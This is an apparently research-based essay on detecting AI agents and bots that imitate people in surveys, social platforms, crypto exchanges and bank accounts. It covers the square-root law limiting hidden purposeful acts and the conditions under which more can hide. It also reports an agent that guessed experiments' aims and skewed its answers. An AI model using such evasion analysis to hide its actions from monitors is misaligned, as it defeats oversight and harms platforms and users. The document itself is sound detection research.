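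The agent's other answers also differed from people's. It named 75% of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood calls unrealistically high. In a repeat of an experiment on attitudes to war, 57% of the agent's answers supported a strike on a non-democracy and 23% supported a strike on a democracy, compared with 50% and 41% among people in an earlier study. In most cases the agent had guessed what the experiment was testing, and its answers favored the expected result. Differences this large would be obvious in a few hundred responses if all of them came from agents, but one respondent's answer would reveal little.

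Westwood generated the main set of answers without entering them into a survey page, so the results provide little evidence about typing or mouse movements. Zhang and colleagues later gave commercial agents an extended version of Westwood's instructions, and their five tests detected every agent that worked without human help. Zhang and colleagues did not test Westwood's original agent, which entered its answers differently.

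In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected that no one could independently validate Westwood's result because the code was withheld. They also questioned whether the result applied to real surveys, since the study never tested the agent in a real panel, the pool of registered respondents from which a company draws its samples. In a panel, an agent would need a believable account history and would have to avoid detection across many surveys. *PNAS* rejected the reply in May 2026. One of its authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company.

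The objection about code is only partly right. Westwood reports publishing the code that generates and analyzes the answers, and withholding only the scripts that submit them to a survey, to prevent misuse. Other researchers can therefore check the answers but not whether the agent could submit them undetected. The objection about panels is stronger, because the study tested single surveys, not an account's history.

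### Counting agents in real survey panels

An April 2026 study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, tried to measure how many agents take part in real surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). The study's abstract instead describes 13 samples from 10 platforms and gives a range of 11% to 16% for MTurk. According to the abstract, the flagged responses looked more like the work of traditional bots than of language models.

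Prolific funded the study and built the detector, and two of the study's authors, including the lead author, Gordon, work there. The detector had made no errors on 125 surveys completed by agents and 124 completed by people. But with only 124 people tested, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2.4%. That is higher than the share of responses it flagged on platforms other than MTurk, so those flagged responses could all have come from people.

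The detector could also have missed agents. The 125 agent surveys came from only five programs, one of which Prolific had built to avoid detection, so the results don't show how well the detector would work against other programs. The human sample had a weakness too, because Gordon recruited participants through Prolific and relied on their high approval ratings without meeting them. Westwood told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in the outcome and that outside researchers could not verify the findings without access to the detector.

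Zhang and colleagues had a better human baseline because they knew their 211 in-person participants were people. Their five tests flagged 2.4% of these participants, 6% of 200 Prolific respondents and 41% of 100 MTurk respondents, with five other platforms in between. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was not significant, so they describe the two rates as comparable. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from just below zero to about 7.5 percentage points, so the data are compatible both with no agents on Prolific and with about one in every 14 responses coming from an agent. People who pasted in text or looked up answers could also account for some of the difference.

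CloudResearch, another company that supplies survey respondents, has reported a much lower rate. In *The Bots Have Arrived*, Robinson puts fully autonomous agents at less than 0.1% of the company's traffic. Like the other figures, this one counts only the agents that a detector caught.

A blind test with known answers would provide better evidence about the detectors. CloudResearch's *The Bot Olympics* (2026) describes a competition, repeated every three months, in which 500 verified people and 500 AI agents take the same survey. Researchers at MIT judge how well detectors tell them apart and publish both error rates. CloudResearch offers $50,000 for an agent that gets past its detector. A detector that flagged none of the 500 people would probably have a true false-positive rate below 0.6%, a much tighter limit than a test on 124 people can give. However, if a few programs produce all 500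 AI sessions, the test does not cover 500 independent mimics, and someone who already profits from an undetected agent has little reason to enter it.

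## Evidence from the actor's purpose, linked accounts and reactions to events

Most operators run a mimic to promote a product, win a game or move money, so some of its acts have to serve that goal. A program that copied a real customer in every respect would escape every detector, but it would do nothing for its operator that the customer wouldn't have done. The operator's purpose therefore leaves evidence even when the rest of the imitation is perfect.

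### Twenty hidden votes among ten thousand

Suppose members of a website vote on posts about a political party, and each human vote is equally likely to be up or down, independent of the others. An operator uses a program to raise the party's scores. Most of the program's votes copy the human pattern, but a few are always upvotes. The program can't offset these with extra downvotes, because that would cancel their effect on the scores.

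In 10,000 votes, a person casts an average of 5,000 up votes, with a standard deviation of 50. If the program casts 20 of its votes as up votes to serve its goal, its average rises to 5,010, a fifth of a standard deviation, because on average ten of those 20 would have been up votes anyway. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best detector catches such a program 1.7% of the time.

Over a million votes, the standard deviation is 500, so 200 purposeful votes cause the same shift relative to the standard deviation. Only ten times as many purposeful votes can be hidden in a record a hundred times as long. This is the square-root law of covert communication, the study of how to send a message without revealing that anyone is sending one. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved it for a radio sender who hides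 a signal in background noise. In n uses of the channel, the sender can hide a number of bits proportional to √n. As n grows, a sender who tries to hide more will either be caught or send a message the receiver can't read reliably.

The same steps work for behavior. Let p be the human distribution of acts and q the distribution of purposeful ones. If a fraction f of the program's acts are purposeful, the program's distribution is (1 − f)p + fq, which differs from the human one by f(q − p). For small f, the Kullback–Leibler divergence per act is about

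D ≈ f²χ² ÷ 2, where χ² = Σ (q − p)² ÷ p

The fraction is squared because the program performs some acts too often and others too rarely, and to first order these differences cancel. The quantity χ² is the chi-square divergence of purposeful acts from human ones. Over n independent acts the evidence adds up to nD, so it grows as n·f². Pinsker's inequality says that total variation distance (TV) is at most the square root of half the divergence, so

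TV ≤ ½ × f × √(nχ²)

To keep TV at or below a chosen limit, the program can therefore perform this many purposeful acts:

nf = 2 × TV × √(n ÷ χ²)

In the voting example, χ² is exactly 1, and a TV of 0.1 allows 20 acts among 10,000 and 200 among a million. Letzepis (2018) derives nearly the same limit without Pinsker's inequality in *A Finite Block Length Achievability Bound for Low Probability of Detection Communication*. That limit is about 2% lower in this example.

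Acts that people rarely perform are much harder to hide. If the actor's purposeful acts are all of one kind that makes up 1% of human acts, χ² is 99 and the actor can hide only about two of them among 10,000 acts.

The program also has to use a smaller share of its votes for its goal over time. If its first 10,000 votes hide 20 purposeful ones, the next 10,000 can hide only eight more. *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* (Yu, Wei and Luo, 2020) shows that, for radio signals, total variation distance approaches 1 if the signal's relative strength shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, and 0 if it shrinks faster. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a program that keeps using one vote in ten for its goal has a 90% chance of being caught after about 1,300 votes.

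Voting at a human pace makes this limit more restrictive. At 100 votes a day, an account needs 100 days to cast 10,000 votes and 27 years to cast a million. It can therefore hide only about 20 purposeful votes in its first three months, and voting faster would itself look suspicious. But the limit applies to the number of acts, not their value, so it may not matter to an operator who needs only one large payment.

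### When more than √n acts can hide

The calculation assumes that acts are independent, that the detector knows the human pattern exactly, that the program's other acts match that pattern perfectly, and that the program can't adjust those other acts to compensate. The result depends heavily on the last assumption. Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015) show in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* that if some mixture of the sender's signals looks exactly like silence, the amount of hidden information can grow in proportion to n.

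If the website counts up and down votes on all posts, not just those about the party, the program can vote the party up and other posts down. Half of its votes can then serve its goal without changing the total. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin, 2026) finds that such compensation is easier when the sender has more kinds of signal than the detector can tell apart. A website should therefore measure something the goal itself changes, such as votes on the party's posts, because compensating there would work against the goal.

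Network traffic is a closer parallel to an account's log. *Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion* (Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues, 2019) considers a sender who adds packets to someone else's data stream and a watcher who sees only the packets' timing. By the paper's formula, the sender can hide about 14 extra packets among 10,000 if the normal stream is a Poisson process and the total variation distance (TV) is at most 0.1. The watcher can catch a sender who adds many more just by counting packets.

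A sender can hide much more information by delaying existing packets. According to *Covert Communications on Poisson Packet Channels* (2016), the amount can then grow in proportion to the length of the stream, if sender and receiver share a secret. Similarly, a program may escape the square-root limit if it serves its goal by choosing when to perform acts it would have performed anyway.

*Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the detector has all the information it could physically obtain and subtracts whatever it can predict before testing the rest. The sender can then hide less, but the amount still grows as √n.

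For example, suppose half the posts about the party are well written, and people vote up 90% of those and 10% of the others, so they still vote up half the time overall. If the website takes writing quality into account, purposeful up votes on badly written posts are easier to detect. The average χ² rises to about 4.6, and the program can hide 9 purposeful votes among 10,000 instead of 20. Among a million votes it can hide about 94, so a hundred times as many votes still hide only about ten times as many purposeful ones.

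Lasting uncertainty about the human pattern can change how fast hidden information grows with n. ZivariFard and colleagues list it among the conditions that allow growth in proportion to n, and Ahmadi and colleagues exclude it from their theorem. This uncertainty is normal for accounts because people differ. Suppose people's rates of voting up vary around 50% with a standard deviation of only two percentage points, and the website doesn't know the rate of the person it is supposedly watching. By the same standard, a program can then hide about 80 purposeful votes among 10,000 and 8,000 among a million. Real political opinions vary far more than that, so one account's bias toward a party is weak evidence of a program.

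### What linking accounts changes

An operator who needs more than 20 hidden votes in 100 days can run more accounts. If the website judges N accounts of n acts each separately, the operator can hide on the order of √n purposeful acts in each account, or N√n in total. If the website knows that the accounts belong together, it can treat them as one record of Nn acts, in which the operator can hide only on the order of √(Nn).

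With 100 accounts of 10,000 votes each and the same limit on TV, the operator can hide 2,000 purposeful votes in total if nobody can link the accounts, but only 200, or two per account, if the website can link them. Researchers who look for messages hidden in images face the same problem. *Steganographer Identification* (2019) describes how a sender can spread a message over many images, and how an analyst can counter this by pooling the evidence from all of one suspect's images.

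The website must first identify which accounts belong together. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a test that wrongly links one pair in a million would link 500,000 unrelated pairs. Evidence for a link therefore has to be much stronger than evidence against a single account. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) divides the research on such evidence into studies of when accounts are active, what they share, such as web links, and their patterns of behavior.

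### DeBot and accounts that act in step

DeBot, which monitored Twitter from August 2015, detected bots from timing alone. Its principle was that a group of accounts that stays closely synchronized for long enough can't be human. *Temporal Patterns in Bot Activities* (Chavoshi, Hamooni and Mueen, 2017) reports that DeBot had found 700,000 bots by February 2017.

They considered 40 synchronized posts in an hour enough to identify two accounts as bots, even among a billion users. Suppose a person has a one-in-four chance of posting each time another user posts. By their formula, the chance that any two of the billion accounts match by coincidence is about 35% for 30 posts in a row, but less than one in a million for 40.

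The formula assumes that users act independently, but people reacting to the same event do not. On two days in April 2016, DeBot flagged about 12,000 accounts, most of them supporting three bands in an online fan vote. Chavoshi and colleagues suggest that someone had hired bots to promote the bands or cast votes. Some of the accounts may have belonged to real fans posting at the same moments.

Linked accounts can also be synchronized in actions that their operators neglect to disguise. Two accounts' total activity over 18 hours seemed unrelated, but they deleted posts in perfect step. The bots may have deleted posts to hide how much they were posting. In two hours, they posted 13.8 times and deleted 9.4 posts on average, while ordinary users posted 5.1 times and deleted 0.7. Both groups had a net gain of 4.4 posts, so a detector that measured only how fast accounts grew would have missed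 the bots.

Chavoshi and colleagues concede that bots can easily avoid this kind of detection. The method also finds few links among recent AI agents. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) looked for common control among 174,458 AI-agent accounts. Only 27 belonged to groups of more than ten accounts that posted in the same thread within five seconds. A check for near-duplicate content flagged 80,960 accounts, but it also caught agents that merely repeated themselves.

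### Shared links, repeated text and similar habits

Accounts that serve the same goal often direct people to the same place, such as a website they advertise, but unrelated people also share popular links. Suppose two accounts each post 50 different links, chosen at random from 1,000. They will have 2.5 links in common on average, and fewer than one such pair in 10,000 will have ten or more. But if both accounts choose from the same 100 popular links, they will have 25 in common on average, and ten would be surprisingly few.

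*A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) shuffles the connections between accounts and the items they share, then measures how often chance alone produces as much similarity as the real accounts show. It adjusts for how active each account is and how popular each item is. It also combines several kinds of similarity, which helps when no single kind is conclusive.

Accounts can also post identical text without coordinating. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found at least one sign of coordination in 13.7% of 27,270 agents on Moltbook. The largest case was one message posted 2,411 times under 136 names. But that message was a command to create a digital token, so many separate owners could have told their agents to post it.

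In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested what happens when a campaign avoids obvious repetition. They took real messages from up to 195 public Telegram channels and added invented campaigns of 5 to 20 channels, with posts written by a language model. Each campaign channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four that pushed a fictional story. Because the researchers had created the campaigns themselves, they knew which channels were part of a campaign.

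| What the detector compares | Easy campaign | AUC | Harder campaign | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Channels copy the same text | 1.00 | Each channel rewords it | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting times | All post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vague campaign post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

Comparing meaning still worked when channels reworded the story or wrote in different languages. Despite a high AUC, it failed in practice against the quiet campaigns, because on average at most one of the ten channels the detector ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

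When the detector caught 80% of the channels in the hardest quiet campaign, it also wrongly flagged 16.6% of real channels. It wrongly flagged 29% of channels that collect reports from public sources but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels. Channels that relay the same news resemble one another whether or not anyone coordinates them. Real operators might do better or worse than these campaigns, whose channels had only two weeks of history.

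Accounts run by the same program can also resemble one another, for example when they replay records from one finite library. But a shared language model can make unrelated accounts look linked. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also used one model to simulate 100 separate Telegram channels. These channels scored about 40 times higher than the real ones on similarity of meaning, and the detector could barely pick out a campaign among them. As more people use the same few models to write for them, similar writing will become weaker evidence of a common operator.

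*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that language-model agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control. An operator who gives many agents the same goal may therefore unintentionally create detectable links between them.

### Changing the situation

A website can also change a page, for example by adding a form field, and observe how each account reacts. A mimic trained only on earlier sessions has no examples of how people respond to the new field, so its behavior may differ greatly from theirs even if it matches perfectly on the unchanged page.

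Suppose a website moves its "confirm" button without warning. Out of habit, 60% of people first click where it used to be, while a program that reads the page's code makes this mistake only 5% of the time. If the website makes five such changes over several months, and reactions to them are independent, flagging the accounts that never make the mistake would catch 77% of programs with a false-positive rate of 1%. The real false-positive rate would probably be higher, because some people are always careful.

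An unexpected question is a similar test, because an automated account's answer and the hesitation before it can both differ from a person's. An outage also tests how accounts react, although the results can be hard to interpret, as the Moltbook shutdown showed. Failures on the operator's side can provide evidence too. Chavoshi and colleagues found a bot that posted every four seconds and then paused for 32, possibly because the system controlling it had failed. If many accounts pause at once while the website is working normally, they may depend on the same system.

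The war between Iran and Israel that began on June 13, 2025 was an unplanned test of this kind for the simulated Telegram channels. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built the channels from posts published between March and May 2025 and ran them through the war. The model received no direct notice of the war, but the simulated channels had access to real posts from official and state-run channels. On the first day, the real channels published 10.6 times as many messages about the region's conflicts as on a typical day the week before. The simulated channels published 2.2 times as many, or 3.0 times in a version with more realistic topics.

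Part of this gap came from the simulation's design. The software set how often each channel became active based on that channel's habits before the war, and allowed at most five messages each time. A program that could act more often might have reacted more strongly. The comparison also combines 100 channels, so any single channel's reaction would be weaker evidence.

The simulation also supports the main objection to such tests, that a capable model can respond sensibly to situations it has never seen. Over three months, the simulated channels' daily attention to the conflict had a correlation of 0.86 with the real pattern, compared with 0.64 for a simpler program that posted more whenever official channels did. A language model can also fill in a new form field correctly, and an operator can have a person take over when something unusual happens.

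A sensible response to a change in a website isn't necessarily typical, however. People overlook new fields, click in the wrong place and give up. A mimic has to do these things as often as people do, without any records of how people responded to the change. The site's owners lack those records too. To set a false-positive rate of 1%, they first have to test the change on hundreds of people they know to be real, and by then the mimics' operators may have seen it and adapted their programs.

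These tests also burden real users. A question that takes ten seconds to answer takes a million customers about 2,800 hours in total. Moving a button is harder on people who have memorized the page because they can't see it well, and an AI agent that a customer has authorized may fail a test meant for unauthorized programs. Testing only the 1% of accounts that already look most suspicious cuts the 2,800 hours to 28, but it leaves out any mimic whose ordinary behavior looks human, which is the kind these tests are most needed to catch.

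## Applying the test to financial accounts

Every payment has an amount and a counterparty and changes a balance, so a bank or exchange can test more than an account's pattern of clicks or posts. Some observers see more of this data than others.

| Observer | Can see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Times, amounts, payees, balances, login behavior, the holder's stated identity | The customer's accounts at other banks |
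| Crypto exchange | Every order and trade with the trader's ID, deposits, login behavior | Whether one person controls several IDs |
| Outsider with an exchange's public data | Time, price and size of each trade | Who traded |
| Blockchain analyst | Every transfer between addresses, with its time and amount, and every balance | Names and login behavior |

When a customer's software sends payments directly to the bank, the bank also has no login behavior to examine, including the typing and pointer movements that identified most browsing agents, so it can test only the transactions.

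### Patterns that plain random numbers miss

Suppose a program pays random amounts to random shops at random times. Most customers make few payments at night because they are asleep. If the program makes six payments a day, the chance that it makes none between midnight and 8 a.m. in a given week is less than one in ten million.

People also like round amounts. If 30% of customers' transfers to friends are multiples of ten euros, a person has about a 1% chance of making 13 such transfers with no multiple of ten, while a program that draws amounts at random to the cent has about a 99% chance.

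Customers keep returning to the same payees. A customer who makes 20 of 30 payments at five favorite shops, four at each, produces at least 30 pairs of payments to the same shop. If a program instead picks each payee from 1,000 equally likely shops, fewer than one of the 435 possible pairs will match on average.

When a person is paid on a regular date, the amounts they spend vary with their account balance. Someone whose wages arrive on the 25th may pay rent on the 26th, spend freely for a week and be careful by the 20th. Payments randomly generated without regard to the balance don't follow this cycle, and sooner or later they overdraw the account.

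These figures are invented, and real customers differ in all four habits. The habits also depend on one another, since the same rent has to be paid to the same landlord soon after the wages arrive.

### Fake trades on crypto exchanges

The best-known large test of such patterns concerns wash trading, in which one party secretly takes both sides of a trade to make a market look busy. *Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong, Li and colleagues, 2021) examined 448 million trades in four cryptocurrencies on 29 exchanges between July and November 2019. Three of the exchanges held a New York State license, and the researchers called the other 26 unregulated. They expected genuine trade sizes to show three regularities that machine-made trades would lack.

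One is Benford's law, which gives the share of numbers that begin with the digit d as

log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30.1% of numbers should begin with 1 and 4.6% with 9. The law tends to hold for quantities that grow or shrink by percentages, as a trader's wealth does. If a program picks whole numbers from 1 to 999 with equal probability, each leading digit appears 11.1% of the time. If people's trade amounts followed the law exactly, flagging accounts with at most seven leading 1s in 50 independent trades would catch 81% of such programs and fewer than 1% of people.

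Cong and colleagues also expected trades to cluster at round sizes. On one licensed exchange, trades of exactly 0.02 bitcoin made up 16.4% of all trades between 0.015 and 0.025, while the most common non-round size nearby made up 2.5%. For the largest trades, they expected the share of trades larger than x to fall as x^(−α), with α between 1 and 2, as in stock markets.

| Result | Licensed exchanges (3) | Unregulated, more web traffic (10) | Unregulated, less web traffic (16) |
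|---|---|---|---|
| Violates Benford's law in at least one currency | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| No clustering at round sizes in any currency | 0% | 30% | 50% |
| α outside 1 to 2 in at least one currency | 0% | 50% | 81% |
| Average share of tests failed | 0% | 21% | 62% |
| Estimated share of volume that is fake | Used as the benchmark | 53% | 82% |

On one licensed exchange, 32.75% of bitcoin trades began with a 1, and the researchers counted this as agreement with Benford's law, which predicts 30.1%. They can't have treated every trade as an independent observation, because in a sample of one million independent trades that gap would be 58 standard errors. They therefore seem to have judged by the size of the departure, which is reasonable because real traders follow the law only roughly.

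The estimates of fake volume are weaker evidence than the failed tests because they depend on how much lawful trading is automated. Suppose licensed exchanges have 70 units of volume in unrounded sizes for every 30 in round ones. If an unregulated exchange has 90 unrounded units and 10 round ones, the same ratio implies that about 23 of the unrounded units are lawful, and the other 67 count as fake. If lawful programs were twice as active there, the lawful unrounded volume would double to about 47 units, and the fake share would fall from 67% to 43%.

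Cong and colleagues argue that trading programs work much the same way everywhere, and they got similar estimates after adjusting for the exchanges' age and web traffic. But the round-size method labeled more than half the volume on Binance, Huobi and OKEx fake on average, even though these three large exchanges followed Benford's law in every currency and failed only one or two tests. Using Benford's law instead, the researchers estimated that 16.3% of volume on unregulated exchanges was fake, compared with 77.5% using round sizes. They regard the lower figure as a minimum because the size of a fake trade can begin with any digit.

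### Checking the tests against known fakes

Records leaked from Mt. Gox, an early bitcoin exchange, include the IDs of both parties to each trade. *Direct Evidence of Bitcoin Wash Trading* (Aloosh and Li, 2023) reports about 115,000 trades between 2011 and 2013 in which the same ID bought and sold, or 2% of all trades in the period. This count is a minimum, since one person could register several IDs with different email addresses.

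Benford's law worked well on these data. The first digits of the known wash trades clearly departed from it, while those of the other trades did not. The round-size test failed at first because Bitcoin's price had ranged from about $1 to $400, and a size that is round for a small trade may not be round for a large one. Once Aloosh and Li defined round sizes relative to the size of the trade, genuine trades clustered at them, while wash trades mostly did not.

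The test of the largest trades would have led an investigator to clear the wash trades and suspect the genuine ones. Wash trades had an α of 1.6 or 1.9, depending on the method, which is inside the range supposed to indicate genuine trading. The other trades had an α of 2.1 or 2.7, which is outside it.

Aloosh and Li also point out that all these tests describe groups of trades and can't label a single trade as fake. The same caution applies to a single account. A commuter who pays the same €3.20 fare 40 times a month violates Benford's law badly, even if customers as a whole follow it.

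### What a trader who knew the tests could correct

All three of Cong and colleagues' tests use only the distribution of trade sizes, so a program whose trade sizes matched genuine ones would pass them. Cong and colleagues concede that wash traders may adapt. The known fake trades at Mt. Gox are probably easier to catch than today's, because outsiders couldn't see trader IDs and the culprits had little reason to disguise their trades.

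Relations between quantities are harder to correct. *Detecting Unusual Trading Patterns on Cryptocurrency Exchanges by Means of Complexity Measures* (Zwydak, Wątorek and colleagues, 2026) examines three currencies on four exchanges from April to June 2025. After mid-May, the number of bitcoin and ether trades on the exchange Bitget rose sharply, but neither the volume traded nor the size of price movements rose in proportion. The number of trades also became less closely tied to volume and price, and its short-term pattern grew more irregular. These changes were not visible in prices alone. Trades of normal size would have restored the link with volume, though probably not the link with price movements. Zwydak and colleagues stress that the anomaly does not prove wash trading.

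Knowing who controls the accounts helps more than any of these statistics. Ng (2024), in *Outsourced Cryptocurrency Wash Trading*, studied a case in which the FBI had created a token, NexFundAI, to catch firms that sell fake trading volume. A firm called CLS Global agreed to produce fake volume for $4,000 a month and traded through 30 blockchain accounts (wallets). Over 27 days it made 374 purchases and 366 sales. That near balance is weak evidence by itself, because 740 coin tosses would typically leave a difference of about 27. But single wallets often mostly bought or mostly sold, while the group as a whole bought back within a day most of the tokens it had sold, a pattern that testing the wallets one at a time would have missed.

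Estimates for the prediction market Polymarket also depend heavily on which accounts an analyst links. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) counts only trades by an account with itself and immediate round trips between two accounts, and finds a median of 0.97% across 600 markets. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) also considers whom an account's trading partners trade with, and flags 13.8% of traded shares. The two studies cover different markets, so the difference in method may explain only part of the gap.

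### Automated accounts on blockchains

Niedermayer, Saggese and Haslhofer (2024), in *Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain*, asked more directly whether a program operates an account. Of the 270 addresses that sent transactions in two blocks (batches of transactions) in September 2022, annotators labeled 133 as human and 137 as bots. The researchers computed 83 features from about two weeks of activity. One is the average of the longest pauses in each two-day period, which should be long for humans because they sleep. Others measure round amounts, agreement with Benford's law and the spread of activity over the hours of the day.

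The best classifier was right 83% of the time. The most useful features were the timing, frequency and fee settings of outgoing transactions. If it misclassified people and automated accounts at the same rate, it would wrongly flag 17% of people, far too many for a bank.

Part of that error may come from the labels. The first two annotators disagreed on 31 of the 270 addresses, and nobody knew for certain which addresses were bots. The annotators also looked at summaries of each address's activity, so the classifier may partly have learned their idea of a bot. Busy accounts are more likely to appear in any given block, so the sample is weak evidence about programs that pay three times a week.

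*Characterizing EOSIO Blockchain* (2020), which studied another blockchain, also found more bots by analyzing links between accounts than by judging accounts individually. Of the 381,008 bot accounts it identified, a classifier of individual accounts found only 29,448, and group analysis found the rest.

### AI agents that pay

When lawful customers are programs too, automation no longer marks an account as suspicious. This is already true of x402, a protocol that lets software, including AI agents, pay for online services with a digital dollar called USDC. On the blockchain, such a payment looks like any other authorized USDC transfer (*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, 2026).

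*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on the blockchain Base between September 2025 and June 2026, totaling $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. Inflating the count was cheap because companies that process x402 payments covered the blockchain fees, and it was worthwhile because public rankings rewarded services with many payments. Thousands of identical tiny payments at regular intervals are usually a warning sign, but they were useless as one here because an honest agent may also make them.

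Ling and colleagues therefore asked whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's own group of linked accounts. In 21% of payments it provably did not, either because a wallet paid itself or because the group was completely closed. Another 64% stayed inside a linked group that was not completely closed. One operator's wallets made 31.6 million payments to a central account, which returned 98% of the money to the wallet that had funded them. The remaining 15% went to recipients whom the researchers could not link to the payer, but who may not have been independent.

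Payment timing still partly distinguished the groups. The researchers measured how strongly each payer's activity rose and fell over the day, on a scale from 0 (an even rate around the clock) to 2 (every payment at the same time of day). The median was 0.79 for payers of publicly advertised services and 0.08 for those in the provably fictitious group. The measure separated these two groups with an AUC of 0.85, and separated advertised-service payers from the larger set of linked groups with an AUC of 0.78.

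The daily rhythm may come from people asking their agents to buy things, so it could show that a person wanted the purchase but not whether a person or an agent made it. The rhythm is also too weak to use alone. If the scores followed normal distributions, an AUC of 0.85 would give a power of only 5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An account with only 50 payments at random times would still score about 0.25 on average.

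Operators had set up their wallets to last, and only 2% of the payers in fictitious or linked groups were active on just one day, compared with 73% of all payers. This contradicts another common assumption, that wallets used for a single day belong to bots.

### Who has more data

Financial firms have far more records of human activity than almost any operator of a mimic could obtain. According to *CADENCE* (2026), the PRAGMA family of banking models was trained on 24 billion events from the accounts of 26 million users, and Visa's TREASURE was trained on six billion card transactions. *TREASURE* (Yeh and Saini, 2025) reports that Visa's model detects abnormal behavior 111% better than the systems already in use.

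Such models can also carry what they learn into new settings. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026) describes a model from the payment company Ant International that combines an account's history, transaction details and links between accounts. Adapting it to a new business gave results 34.5% better than training the same model from scratch.

These results concern fraud and other abnormal behavior. Detecting a mimic that behaves normally is a different task, and a larger model doesn't improve every prediction. Increasing PRAGMA's size a hundredfold did little to improve its predictions of whether a subscription payment would repeat the next month.

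A more fundamental limit is the length of the suspect account's record, which billions of other people's payments don't extend. PRAGMA's data contain about 920 events per user. In the earlier worst-case calculation with 10,000 possible actions, the bank needed about one observation of the account for every 20 that the mimic had learned from. If an operator has the full records of 1,000 customers, or 920,000 events, the bank needs about 46,000 events, 50 times as many as an average account provides. More human data wouldn't reduce that number, because the calculation already assumes that the bank knows the human frequencies exactly. If the mimic had learned from the records of only 20 customers, the bank could detect it from about as many events as one average account provides.

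The bank's data help most by showing patterns, such as how spending depends on the balance. A mimic that doesn't reproduce these patterns can fail much sooner than the worst case suggests.

The same technology can also produce imitations. *TransactionGPT* (2025), another Visa model, detects unusual transactions and generates realistic sequences of future transactions. An operator who obtained a model like this would gain much of what it had learned from private records without needing the records.

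### False alarms among ten million accounts

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms when mimics are rare. Suppose a bank has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to mimics. A detector with 90% power and a false-positive rate of 0.1% catches 900 mimics and wrongly flags about 10,000 real customers, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts are mimics.

The calculation is simplest in odds:

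odds after a flag = odds before × (power ÷ false-positive rate)

Before an account is flagged, the odds that it is a mimic are 1 to 9,999. A flag from this detector multiplies those odds by 900, to about 1 to 11. For a flagged account to be more likely than not a mimic, the bank needs a flag that multiplies the odds by about 10,000.

It can get one by watching longer. The table uses the mimic with an AUC of 0.70 per session and keeps power at 90%.

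| False-positive rate | Independent sessions needed | Real customers flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are mimics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 | 100,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 35 | 10,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 46 | 1,000 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 56 | 100 | 90% |

Requiring 56 sessions instead of 35 removes 99% of the false alarms, but for a customer who logs in once a week, it adds about five months to the test, during which the mimic can keep operating. Many accounts are too new or too rarely used to provide 56 sessions, and correlation between sessions raises the number needed.

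The strictest rates are also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is at most 0.001%, the bank would have to test about 300,000 accounts it knew were operated by people and get no false alarms. It has millions of customers but doesn't know for certain which accounts people operate. The table's figures also depend on customers' scores following a normal distribution even very far from the average, where a few unusual customers could easily exceed the number that distribution predicts.

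Lawful software is one likely source of such customers. If one customer in 1,000 has authorized a program that behaves like the mimics, the bank will flag most of those 10,000 accounts at any cutoff that catches the mimics. Watching the accounts for longer won't help, because these programs differ from the mimics only in having the customer's authorization.

### What a flag can justify

A bank should require stronger evidence for a response that does more harm to an innocent customer. Having an employee review the account does not harm the customer. If each review takes 15 minutes, reviewing the 10,900 flags at a false-positive rate of 0.1% takes about 2,700 hours, and reviewing the 1,000 flags at 0.001% takes 250. But a review may add little evidence if the reviewer sees only the records the detector used.

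Blocking an account can leave a customer unable to pay rent. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the bank would block 11 real customers for every mimic, so blocking makes sense only if the benefit of stopping one mimic outweighs the harm of wrongly blocking 11 customers. At 0.001%, the bank would block nine mimics for every real customer. A temporary hold on one large, unusual payment does less damage than closing an account, so the bank can justify it with weaker evidence.

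Asking the account holder for identification falls between the two, and it gives the bank evidence beyond the account's behavior. Suppose 95% of real customers complete the check and 80% of mimics' operators fail or don't respond. Of the 10,900 accounts flagged at 0.1%, about 500 real customers and 720 mimics would remain flagged, which raises the share of mimics from 8% to 59%. Those 500 customers may be ill, abroad or without the right documents, so the bank still needs to give them a way to appeal.

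### What proof of identity adds

When behavior can't show whether an account is automated, identification can at least establish that a real person is responsible for it and limit how many accounts one person opens. CLS Global could use 30 wallets because a blockchain wallet requires no proof of identity, and Mt. Gox users needed only another email address to open another account. Jiasun Li, one of the two researchers who studied the Mt. Gox records, recommends in George Mason University's *Self-dealing has a long history on crypto exchanges* (2024) that crypto exchanges identify traders as strictly as stock exchanges do. Cryptographic methods could instead establish that each trader is a different person without revealing who they are.

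If each person can have only one account, an operator who wants 100 accounts needs 100 people's identities. Operators can still steal or rent identities, so the rule makes large groups of mimics more expensive but not impossible.

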